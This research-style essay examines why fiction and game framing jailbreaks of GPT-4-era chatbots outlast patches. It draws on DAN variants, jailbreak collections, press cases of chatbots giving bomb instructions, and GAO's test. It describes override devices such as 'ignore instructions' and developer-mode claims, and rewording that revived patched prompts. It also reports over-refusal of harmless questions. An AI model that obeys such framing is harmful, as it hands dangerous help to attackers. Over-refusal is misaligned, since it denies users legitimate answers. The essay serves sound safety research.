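# Game and fiction framing attacks on GPT-4-era chatbots: why they outlast patches against direct jailbreaks

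## Safety training, patches and the fictional frame

A framing attack places a request that a chatbot would normally refuse inside a game, story, role or simulation to get the chatbot to answer it. Users began trading such prompts soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and some worked on GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. Developers updated their models against the tricks they knew about, including prompts that simply told the chatbot to ignore its rules. Stories and games have a reputation for being harder to stop. Whether they deserve it depends partly on how developers build and repair these systems, and partly on how researchers count a successful attack.

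### From predicting text to refusing

In pre-training, the first stage of building a large language model, a developer adjusts the model on an enormous collection of books, news articles, computer code and forum threads until it is good at predicting how a given passage continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda knows and what David wants. To continue a forum thread, it has to do the same for real people and match their habits of speech. By the end of pre-training, the model can write as many different characters, including nasty ones, and the developer has not yet trained it to be helpful.

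A developer can get a rough chatbot out of a pretrained language model by giving it a dialogue between a user and an assistant and letting it write the assistant's lines. Post-training makes the chatbot dependable. The developer runs the model on many such dialogues and reinforces the replies that people, or other models, prefer. Some of this training teaches the model to follow instructions, including instructions about the form of the reply. Safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests, and a reply that does so is called a refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early and much-cited study of why safety training fails, describes three objectives that a single model has to serve at once: continuing text, following instructions and staying safe. Safety training had a real effect on ordinary use. According to OpenAI figures cited in the paper, GPT-4 responded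 to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

None of this stops models from playing characters, and developers would not want it to, since novelists need villains and language students need a waiter to practise ordering from. OpenAI has illustrated its own rules with an example in which a developer casts the model as a mathematics tutor for a ninth-grade pupil. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) points out that some developers go further and train models specifically to play roles.

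OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The request implicitly lifts the default against swearing, which is a "guideline", the weakest of five levels of instruction, and can be overridden by context alone. No user or developer can override the "root" rules at the top, such as the one against helping with weapons of mass destruction, so the model can swear as the pirate but can't explain how to make nerve gas. The model has to work out from the text which rules a piece of fiction can relax, and a framing attack tries to make it relax one it should keep. The document came out after GPT-4, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow it.

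### Jailbreaks, direct and framed

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues define it more exactly. The attacker starts with a prompt P, which asks for something the model should refuse, and submits a modified version, P′. The attack succeeds if the model's reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. The attacker can type into the chat window but cannot see the model's internals, edit the developer's instructions or alter earlier messages. Wei and colleagues use a deliberately mild running example, "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" GPT-4 refused to answer the unmodified question.

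Kinds of jailbreak differ in how they change P to P′. A direct jailbreak openly tells the model to ignore its rules. It may announce that the model is now running in a special developer mode, or that somebody has already freed it. A framing attack instead changes the setting of the request, and in its pure form never mentions the rules. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) makes much the same distinction in its classification of seven families of jailbreak. It puts claims of administrator rights and declarations that the model is already jailbroken under "privilege escalation". Role play, stories, jokes, games and requests presented as academic research go under "impersonation attacks and fictional scenarios". The researchers refined the scheme on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked an Italian language model. They labelled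 each conversation with every technique it contained, because attackers often combine several.

The famous early prompts combine role play with an order to break rules. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which a Reddit user posted in 2022, gives the model a character whose main trait is that it has no rules. Wei and colleagues describe it as a dense set of instructions for playing the part, together with a demand that each answer open with the character's name. Two of the prompts they took from a jailbreak-sharing site in April 2023 also pair a role with an order to be immoral or to disregard content policy. When DAN stops working, its failure alone is not enough to tell whether the developer has blocked the role play or the order to break rules. A model that has learned to reject any talk of ignoring policy might still answer inside a story where nobody mentions policy.

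Researchers use "frame" to mean the text around the request, which Chowdhury and colleagues divide into a character, a scenario and instructions about the answer. For the stop-sign question, the character might be somebody whose job involves road signs. The scenario would be a story in which a sign has to come down, and the instructions would set the form of the reply, such as dialogue in that character's voice. The question about tools appears within this text in plain English, neither encoded nor disguised. The attack is puzzling because the model receives the whole harmful request.

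A frame can be realistic. The four that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote for their experiments present the request as academic threat analysis, military intelligence work, a security exercise or the study of a historical case. The researchers keep the wording of each frame's three parts fixed and include or omit each part independently, which gives eight versions of every prompt, from the bare question to the complete frame. The answer instructions need particular scrutiny when someone classifies prompts by hand, because a story that also forbids the model to decline or add a warning contains part of a direct jailbreak.

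### What a patch can recognize

A patch is any change a developer makes to stop a known jailbreak. Developers can make one in four places. The place determines whether the patch can detect a known wording, a kind of frame, or the harmful content itself.

Retraining is the deepest kind of patch. The developer trains the model on examples of the attack paired with the replies it should have given. The model may learn to refuse only one circulating text and its near copies, or it may learn to refuse more readily whenever a request uses that kind of frame. Wei and colleagues saw signs of the broader lesson in Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of April 2023, which refused every role-play attack they tried. It also refused a harmless question, whose answer was "a unicorn", when they put it inside the same role-play prompts. Refusing harmless requests, including ordinary fiction, is called over-refusal,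 and it is a lasting drawback of any patch that reacts to the frame. Developers would much rather have a model that reacts to the harmful request and allows the story, but that is harder to train.

Changing the instructions is quicker. Developers can place a message before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, that describes a current trick, warns against a kind of frame, or repeats that a topic is off limits. OpenAI ranks its own system messages above messages from outside developers and users. But the same model processes both the system message and the attacker's text, so the message helps only as far as training has taught the model to give it precedence.

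Filters are separate programs or models that check what goes into the chatbot or comes out of it. Simple filters match known wordings and fail when someone rewords the prompt. More elaborate ones are classifiers that look for harmful content. Giarrusso and colleagues observe that many deployed filters sort text by the type of harm and don't check how a prompt steers the model. This could be an advantage against a fictional prompt, because a filter on the output isn't given a role in the story and can simply check whether the text contains working instructions. The advantage shrinks if the attacker spreads the request over several innocent-looking turns. Wei and colleagues add that a filter weaker than the model it guards will miss content the model can interpret, such as text in an encoding that only the model can read. A story is easier to filter than encoded text because any language model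 can read it, but a weak filter may still fail to detect that a character's speech amounts to a usable answer.

The last resort is action against accounts, which OpenAI warns may follow misuse. The company also monitors use of its products. Unlike the other measures, monitoring can detect a person who tries one story after another across many conversations. But it doesn't change the model, which will answer the next user who tries the same story.

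Retraining is the only patch that carries over fully to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters or account rules. Many experiments on framing use these models because researchers can control them and inspect their internals. The results are therefore evidence about safety training, but much weaker evidence about whether a commercial chatbot with all four kinds of patch would have let the answer through.

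### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack, as decided by a stated grader. The grader can be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. The measured rate depends heavily on the grader, more so for fiction than for most attacks.

Suppose a researcher puts ten harmful requests into the same story frame. The model refuses two. In five cases it writes the story but leaves out how the characters carry out the plan. In the other three, the dialogue contains a real answer. The measured success rate for these same ten replies depends on the grader. One that looks for stock refusal phrases finds none in eight of the replies and reports 80%. One that checks for specific, usable help reports 30%. A third, trained on plain questions and answers, might mistake the dialogue for harmless fiction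 and report zero.

Real measurements differ just as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried a science-fiction frame on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each. Matching replies against a list of refusal phrases gave 99 successes out of 150. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were gave 56, and a classifier trained on human preferences between answers gave none. The researchers had no independent human labels for these replies, so they could not tell which count was most accurate.

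Human labels suggest that the high figures are less reliable. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated graders. The test data included 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to eight kinds of attack, one of which used fiction. None of these replies was an outright refusal, but people had judged only 73 of them (22%) to be successful jailbreaks. The best grader agreed with the human verdict 95.2% of the time. Another was right in only 64.7% of the cases it marked as successes. The graders also use different definitions of success, and at least one gives credit for incomplete or fictionalized help, which matters a good deal when the attack is a story.

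Success rates also depend on the number of attempts, because many studies count a request as answered if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, an attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. On one of their models, the science-fiction frame scored 32% with one reply per request and 66% with five.

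Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand as refusals, harmful on-topic answers or unclear, but did not score whether the answers were accurate. Their figures therefore measure how often attacks overcome refusal, not how often the attacker gets something useful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and each measures it accurately. A drop from 80% in 2023 to 20% on a newer model may reflect a better defence, but it may equally reflect a stricter grader, fewer attempts or a different list of requests.

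### One prompt or the whole family

The claim that framing attacks outlast patches can mean that a particular prompt, word for word, still works after the developer has tried to block it. It can also mean that the original prompt stops working, but variants with a different character or plot still get answers.

Testing a single prompt is easy because researchers can run the old text again on the updated model. If it fails, that wording no longer works, but other prompts in the same family of attacks still might. Testing the family requires writing new frames, so the result depends on how many the researchers write and how good they are at it. One success shows that the family still works, but judging whether it is a serious threat requires a success rate under stated conditions. A run of failures is limited evidence that the family has been blocked, since a more inventive attacker might have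 succeeded.

Direct jailbreaks, such as commands to ignore the rules, can also be rewritten, so a fair comparison uses as many new wordings and attempts for them as for the stories. Anyone who compares newly written stories with year-old commands will probably find that the stories last longer, whatever the developer has done in the meantime.

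## What users, journalists and official testers found in deployed chatbots

DAN became the best-known jailbreak largely because users kept rewriting it. The first version appeared on Reddit in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Whenever people reported that a version had stopped working, somebody posted a new one. By early February 2023 users had reached version 5, which turned the role into a game where the character lost points for refusing to answer. OpenAI rarely announced what it had changed, so the dates of its patches come mostly from users' complaints that a prompt had stopped working.

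Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, told Wired that "jailbreaks were very simple to write" in those months. Albert ran Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected the prompts and let visitors vote on how well they worked. Many people who used the prompts had no harmful purpose. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) described users who enjoyed getting around the rules for its own sake.

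Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) later traced how DAN spread in *Do Anything Now*. In their collection, the original prompt and its close variants first appear on 8 January 2023, in a Reddit forum for ChatGPT prompts. A month later, variants were appearing in other Reddit forums and on Discord. The last variant in the collection dates from 11 October 2023. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's continued patching may have ended the prompt's use, though by then users also had longer and more elaborate prompts to choose from.

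The most popular of these successors relied more on commands than on a character. Users told ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions, claimed that a developer mode was on, and required it to make up an answer if it didn't know one. That last command is a reason to be careful with early success stories, since it may have produced answers that looked forbidden but were wrong.

### GPT-4 and the press cases

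OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and jailbreaks followed within days. On 16 March Albert posted one on Twitter that asked the model to simulate a program that predicts text. Alex Polyakov, a security researcher, broke GPT-4 in a couple of hours, according to Wired's article of April 2023. He used a game in which two characters hold a conversation. SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, a digest of that article for security researchers, lists GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chat system, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude as systems the game worked on. Bing ran on GPT-4, but Google and Anthropic had trained their own models, so a flaw specific to OpenAI's safety training can't explain the result.

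In September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4's release, the news site TechCrunch reported that a hacker known as Amadon had obtained bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT. He asked the chatbot to play a game, then built up a fantasy world in which its rules did not apply. An explosives expert who reviewed the output for TechCrunch thought the instructions could produce a working device. Amadon also reported the problem to OpenAI through its bug bounty programme. OpenAI replied that model safety problems did not fit such a programme well because they are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly. This applies to fictional framing because the next user can invent a different world.

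The most recent press reports concern attacks that use little or no fiction. *Hackers are learning to exploit chatbot 'personalities'* (Hart, 2026), published by The Verge in May, describes attackers who manipulate a chatbot's personality. According to its subtitle, the best of them pretend that AI can feel. This differs from asking the model to play somebody else, although both approaches depend on its ability to keep up a character. In June, a dispute broke out over a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable that used no fiction, only requests for help with defensive computer security. A commentary quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) argued that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to help with such requests without making it worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches. Developers face the same trade-off when they try to block attacks that use fiction.

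Each of these cases shows that a deployed chatbot, with whatever filters and hidden instructions its developer had added, gave at least one answer it should have refused. The April 2023 and September 2024 cases both used games, and OpenAI updated ChatGPT many times in the seventeen months between them. So a determined person could still find a game that worked after those updates.

These reports prove much less about how often such attacks succeed. A reporter needs only one success for an article, and failed attempts rarely get reported. The two hours Polyakov spent give some idea of the effort involved, but not of how many prompts he tried. Amadon may have been a better writer, luckier or more patient than the people who failed.

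Press reports are also a poor guide to whether stories outlast direct commands, because no reporter describes putting as much effort into new commands as into new stories. It is also hard to track whether a single prompt keeps working after publication. If a reader tries it a week later and gets a refusal, OpenAI may have patched it or the same model may have replied differently by chance, and companies seldom say which.

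### A year of prompts from forums and websites

Shen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by collecting prompts in bulk. They searched for prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 in 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, six Discord groups and several prompt-sharing websites. Of the 15,140 prompts they found, users had labelled 1,405 as jailbreaks. To check the labels, three people independently sorted a random sample of 400 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly.

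The researchers then sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by how closely their wording matched. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and each of these typically involved two user accounts and lasted 42 days. The eleven larger groups lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts each. People copy and adapt prompts that work, so the larger groups probably lasted longer partly because their prompts worked.

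Several of the eleven groups relied on fiction or simulation. The "Virtualization" prompts set up a fictional world, with the model acting as a virtual machine, and put all their other instructions inside it. "Narrative" prompts required answers in the form of a story. The key words of the "Fictional" group include "forest", "house" and "evil twin", but also "DAN", so the story often came with an order to break rules. Basic DAN also mixes fiction and orders. The table also lists "Advanced", the group that relies mainly on commands and claims of a developer mode.

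| Group in Shen and colleagues | Main device | First and last seen in 2023 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Commands and claimed privileges | 8 February to 15 November | 280 |
| Basic | The DAN character, free of rules | 8 January to 11 October | 276 |
| Fictional | Invented characters and settings | 9 March to 29 November | 265 |
| Narrative | Answers told as a story | 28 May to 18 December | 204 |
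| Virtualization | A simulated machine in a fictional world | 28 February to 7 May | 68 |

Fiction has no advantage in these figures. The commands circulated for fifteen days longer than the "Fictional" prompts, and the simulated machine disappeared sooner than any of the other ten. The "Narrative" figure is a minimum, because those prompts were still appearing when the collection ended. But the dates show only when people were posting prompts. A prompt can keep circulating after it stops working, particularly among amateurs, and nearly four in five of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once. Commenters often argued about whether a prompt worked at all.

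The collection may be missing some of the most durable prompts. Discord users explicitly asked one another not to post prompts on public sites, where developers might notice them. One group, "Anarchy", took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The collection also contains far more evidence about GPT-3.5 than about GPT-4. On FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website where users name the model they are targeting, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% for GPT-4. However, at least one user, who refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, soon adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Bard.

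Shen and colleagues mapped all the prompts in the collection by meaning, so that similar texts lay close together. Most of the jailbreaks landed near ordinary prompts about games, players and stories, many of which asked ChatGPT to play a character. This suggests why fiction is hard to patch, since a patch that reacted to everything in that region would make the chatbot refuse many harmless requests.

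### What happened when OpenAI updated the model

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the prompts worked. They had GPT-4 write 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, then checked the questions by hand. They took five prompts from each of the eleven large groups: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They put every question to the model five times inside each of these 55 prompts. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question. For example, if the question was how to build a botnet, explaining what a botnet is did not count.

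OpenAI kept three dated versions of GPT-3.5 available to software developers, so the same prompts could then be run on each. This is the closest thing in the public record to a before-and-after test of a patch.

The average success rate on the March 2023 version was 68.5%. Not all of this was due to the jailbreaks, because the model answered 41% of the questions when researchers asked them directly, and it rarely refused those about political lobbying. The effect of the prompts is clearer for questions about illegal activity, of which the model answered 5.3% when asked directly and 51.7% inside a jailbreak. The June version was almost as easy to break, with an average success rate of 67.1%.

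In the 6 November version, the average success rate fell to 10.3%, and 39 of the 55 jailbreak prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. OpenAI had evidently made a change without announcing it. The change had not made the model stricter about the questions themselves, since the model still answered 41.6% of them when the researchers asked without a jailbreak. On average, asking directly now worked more often than using a jailbreak prompt.

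Shen and colleagues also put harmless questions inside the prompts that had stopped working. The November version refused even to say what 1 + 1 is, so it must have been reacting to the prompt around the question, much as Claude v1.3 did with role play. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard against known jailbreaks, but from outside they could not tell whether OpenAI had retrained the model or put a filter in front of it.

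Rewording the prompts weakened the safeguard, as would be expected if it recognized particular wordings. The researchers reworded them automatically, by machine translation, by asking another model to paraphrase them, or by adding typing errors, so they needed no new idea for a story or a command. Depending on the method, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%. The most effective prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Beating a prompt's original rate usually took fewer than ten rewordings, and four or fewer for the most effective prompts.

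The patch still kept much of its effect against reworded prompts. Even the best rewording method left the average success rate well below June's 67.1%, so either the safeguard recognized more than exact wording or the automatic changes had spoiled some of the prompts. The patch also worked on less famous prompts. For 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller groups, the average fell from 61.4% in June to 16.2% in November, though three of them, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the new version.

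The comparison between versions pools all eleven groups, so it doesn't show whether stories held up better than commands in November. It does show that OpenAI could make most of a year's published jailbreaks fail at once, including fictional ones, and that minor wording changes made many of them work again. Both findings are about GPT-3.5. The researchers tested only the original March 2023 version of GPT-4, on which five of the 55 prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time.

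### Official and industry tests

By late 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had discussed DAN in a short briefing on the misuse of AI, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025). GAO wrote that developers have programmed their systems to stop DAN, but that role play can still succeed, "particularly when combined with other techniques". It gave no figures and did no testing of its own for the briefing, which summarizes expert opinion. In July 2026 researchers at the technology company Cisco tested role play on 15 widely used models, as one of several techniques they applied over many turns of conversation.

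GAO ran its own covert test in the spring of 2026. It has not published its techniques, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included fiction framing. The test still avoids some of the faults of the press cases, and it is relevant to the difference between a known prompt and a new one.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the test of the four chatbots with the most users: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. All four at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but each still produced, in less than 12 hours, information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO attributes this to "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

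Brinsa (2026), a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, describes the testing in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report. The investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They began with ready-made prompts from academic studies, the US standards agency NIST and the research organization MITRE, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, basing each new message on the chatbot's last answer, and got through. Published prompts had stopped working, as most of Shen and colleagues' had by November 2023, but people who could adapt still succeeded.

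GAO set a limit for its tests in advance and checked the chatbots' answers, which journalists rarely do. A test would end when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information or after 24 working hours without any, so a failure would have gone on record. To check the answers, investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from the electricity industry, located some of the materials and visited places the chatbots had suggested. They could not safely verify every step, but these checks provide far better evidence of real help than counting how often a chatbot failed to refuse.

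ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the investigators ran the test only once on each platform and did not disclose which platform gave which answers. Four successes in four attempts make it hard to believe that such failures are rare, but they are too few to establish a failure rate for any one product.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies in the test and told GAO that three fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of about 1% per reply, but ChatGPT failed the test as a whole. Even a low rate can matter, because someone assembling a plan needs only a few useful answers and can ignore the refusals.

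All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. When the report became public on 18 November 2026, the versions GAO had tested were months old. GAO has not repeated the test on the newer versions.

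## Theories of why a fictional frame weakens refusal

Putting a harmful request inside a story does not make the answer safer. If GPT-4 refused a question asked directly but answered it inside a game, the surrounding text must have changed the probabilities of its possible replies. Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations in 2023, both concerning how developers train models. Other writers treat the chatbot itself as a kind of fictional character that a well-written story can replace. These explanations overlap, but they differ on what developers would have to change to block new stories as well as known ones.

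### Competing objectives

A safety-trained model has three objectives that rarely conflict in everyday use: continuing text, following instructions and staying safe. Wei and colleagues explain role-play attacks as a case of competing objectives, in which the attacker writes the prompt so that a refusal would disobey an instruction or be an implausible continuation of the text.

Their simplest example is a direct jailbreak in which the user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model writes the phrase because the instruction is harmless in itself and developers penalize models for refusing harmless instructions. It then has to continue a text that opens with agreement. In the books and web pages used for pre-training, people rarely agree enthusiastically to do something and then refuse in the next sentence, so the model probably goes on to answer. The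 attack lost most of its effect when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting.

A game can create the same conflict without any suspicious command. Its rules are instructions, and nearly all of them are harmless, such as whose turn it is, how a character talks, and what counts as a move. A model that refuses halfway through breaks the rules it has been following. It also breaks the pattern of the text, since characters in fiction seldom stop mid-scene to say they can't assist. A character's informal voice can also make refusal less likely. Wei and colleagues note that a demand for short words has this effect, because models phrase their refusals in formal, professional language.

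### The reward calculation

A short calculation makes the conflict more precise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of safety training in GPT-4's day, a developer first trains a reward model to predict which replies people prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn a high reward without straying too far from those of a base model, usually the model as it was before this stage. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity to maximize as

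average reward − β × KL(p, p0).

Here p0(y) is the probability that the base model gives reply y to a particular prompt, and p(y) is the probability after training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y)/p0(y)) over the trained model's replies. It measures how far training has moved the model from the base model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

At the best possible p, the developer could gain nothing by shifting a little probability from one reply to another. For that to be true, r(y) − β log(p(y)/p0(y)), where r(y) is the reward for reply y, must have the same value for every reply. Solving for p gives

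p(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is older than chatbots. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it for themselves. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which includes a short proof, describes the result as the base model tilted exponentially by the reward. Training of this kind multiplies the old probabilities, so an unlikely reply starts at a disadvantage.

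Suppose that the model can only refuse or answer, and that each kind of reply has a single reward. Write Δ for the advantage of refusing, which is the reward for a refusal minus the reward for an answer, divided by β. The formula then becomes

odds of refusing after training = odds of refusing in the base model × exp(Δ).

In a hypothetical case, the base model would refuse a plainly worded harmful request 20% of the time, so its odds of refusing are 0.25. If Δ is 4, training multiplies those odds by about 55, and the trained model refuses 93% of the time. If the same request is placed inside a game where the base model would refuse only 0.1% of the time, the same reward for refusing produces a trained model that refuses about 5% of the time.

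A developer who discovers the game can train against it until Δ inside that game is 10, which brings the refusal rate back to 96%. The effect on the next game depends on how much of the extra reward carries over:

| Invented case | Base probability of refusing | Δ | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.2 | 4 | 93% |
| Request inside a game | 0.001 | 4 | 5% |
| The same game after a patch | 0.001 | 10 | 96% |
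| A new game, with half the extra reward | 0.001 | 7 | 52% |
| A new game, with none of it | 0.001 | 4 | 5% |

The patch carries over to new frames only if the learned reward also carries over. Korbak and colleagues warn that a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want and that it scores some inputs wrongly. If it has learned to favour refusals only in response to the old game's wording, it will not score them any higher in a new game. If it favours refusals for every request inside the game, the chatbot will refuse harmless requests there too, as Claude v1.3 did with role play.

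Instructions affect the calculation through the reward. If the reward model also favours replies that stay in character as the user asked, a refusal earns less of that reward and Δ shrinks. If Δ fell from 4 to 2, the refusal rate for the plain request would drop from 93% to 65%, even with the base probability of refusal still at 0.2.

Wei and colleagues argue that the trade-off between safety and pre-training is inherent in this method, and that larger models won't remove it. The formula supports their claim about the trade-off, but it doesn't imply that pre-training must outweigh safety training. Offsetting a tenfold drop in the base probability of refusing takes only about 2.3 more units of Δ. Even if the base model would refuse just once in a million tries, an advantage of 14 would make the trained model refuse more often than not. The main difficulty is getting a large enough reward to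 apply in stories that nobody thought of during training.

Lowering β is a possible remedy because it increases the weight of every reward, in new frames as well as old ones, but it also increases the weight of the reward model's mistakes. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring replies, and they cite many cases in which such training made text repetitive or less fluent. They also describe a stricter treatment for absolute prohibitions, which multiplies the probability of any forbidden output by zero, so no story can raise it. Somebody still has to define the forbidden outputs, and a definition that misses working instructions in a character's speech will let them through.

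The formula gives the ideal result for each prompt. Real training algorithms only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) acknowledges, and they can use only a sample of possible prompts. Wei and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's training, so they inferred the conflict from the published objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 is based. The calculation shows how a game could defeat safety training that works on plain requests, but how often that happens in a game absent from training depends on how the model generalizes.

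### Mismatched generalization and the number of frames

Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can follow requests in forms it hasn't learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. Their clearest example is Base64, a way of encoding text as strings of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 apparently learned enough Base64 in pre-training to follow encoded requests, but its safety training probably included few or none.

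Fiction is a less obvious case because stories are in ordinary English and developers can easily include some of them in safety training. But they can't include every story. The closest of Wei and colleagues' examples is a request for an article in the style of a particular website, which was in the model's pretraining data but not in its safety training. A game set in an invented city could be unfamiliar in the same way. The model can play it by combining elements that appeared separately in its training data. Whether its refusals extend as readily to new settings needs to be tested.

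If there are 200 harmful requests and 50 frames, and every request fits every frame, there are 10,000 combinations. A patch that completely blocks one frame stops only 200 of them, or 2%, while a model that recognizes the harmful request in any frame would refuse them all. Training on each combination separately would take 10,000 examples, but 250 might be enough for a model that learned the requests and the frames separately and could combine them.

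Fifty frames is a low figure, because an attacker can mix the parts of a frame. Ten characters, ten scenarios and five sets of instructions give 500 frames, and an eleventh character adds another 50. Wei and colleagues expect the number of weak points to grow combinatorially as models gain abilities, since a more capable model can follow more intricate prompts. But the role-play prompts in their tests worked less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, so greater ability doesn't always help the attacker.

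The 2% figure assumes that all combinations are equally common, but real attackers copy one another. If half of them use the same famous prompt, blocking it stops half the attacks, at least until they find a replacement. Perfect recognition of harmful requests is also unrealistic. Suppose a model misses 5% of the combinations, scattered at random. For any one request, the chance that at least one of the 50 frames gets an answer is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, so an attacker who tries all 50 would usually succeed.

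The model also cannot ignore the frame and judge the bare request, because a story does relax some rules, as it does for OpenAI's swearing pirate. The model has to judge correctly which rules a story relaxes, even in stories unlike those in training.

Mismatched generalization makes Δ smaller in the reward formula, because a reward model that fails to detect the harm gives refusing little or no advantage. The same game might also lower the base probability of refusing. Both explanations can therefore apply to one successful attack, and the success rate alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

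### The chatbot as a character

The pseudonymous writer Janus argued in 2022 that a language model is best understood as a simulator, which continues a text in whatever way is plausible. Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* (2023), an explanation for general readers, retells the story of a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The model had learned nothing in between, but the new wording made this a text in which a clever machine was speaking.

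*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the idea for chatbots. A dialogue typically opens with a short hidden description of a helpful assistant, which the conversation keeps adding to or overwriting. A user can therefore steer the model, deliberately or not, into a role the developer never intended. The training data contains many such roles. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user in February 2023 that it was in love with him, the rejected lovers in novels and films offered an obvious pattern for continuing the conversation.

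Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start, but a language model gives consistent answers without having settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. In the same way, the model keeps a range of possible characters open, and each new line of dialogue narrows the range. On this account, the model has no true self for a jailbreak to uncover, because the role play goes "all the way down". A jailbreak that produces abuse or threats shows that the model can play unpleasant characters.

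The narrowing roughly follows Bayes' rule. A character's weight after a prompt is proportional to its earlier weight multiplied by the probability of that prompt in a text featuring the character. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 99% of the weight starts on careful assistants and 1% on reckless characters who would answer anything. If the user writes an opening scene that is 1,000 times more likely in text featuring the reckless characters than in text featuring the careful assistants, the careful assistants' share falls to about 9%.

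This suggests where the base probability in the reward formula might come from. If careful characters refuse and reckless ones answer, then a story makes refusal less likely by shifting probability from the careful characters to the reckless ones. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. The character view is therefore compatible with the competing objectives theory. It adds the idea that training on one reply can change a whole character, including its behavior in situations that never came up in training.

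### The Waluigi effect

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) drew the most pessimistic conclusion from this view. The essay is named after Waluigi, Luigi's scheming counterpart in Nintendo's video games. Its central claim is that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out.

Nardo gives three related reasons. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them, so a strict rule suggests that someone will break it. Specifying a polite, law-abiding assistant takes a great deal of information, but specifying its rebellious twin takes very little more, because only a few traits are reversed. Stories also tend to pair heroes with antagonists. Nardo sees DAN as ChatGPT's rebellious twin and argues that many jailbreaks work by putting the chatbot into the kind of story where such a twin would appear.

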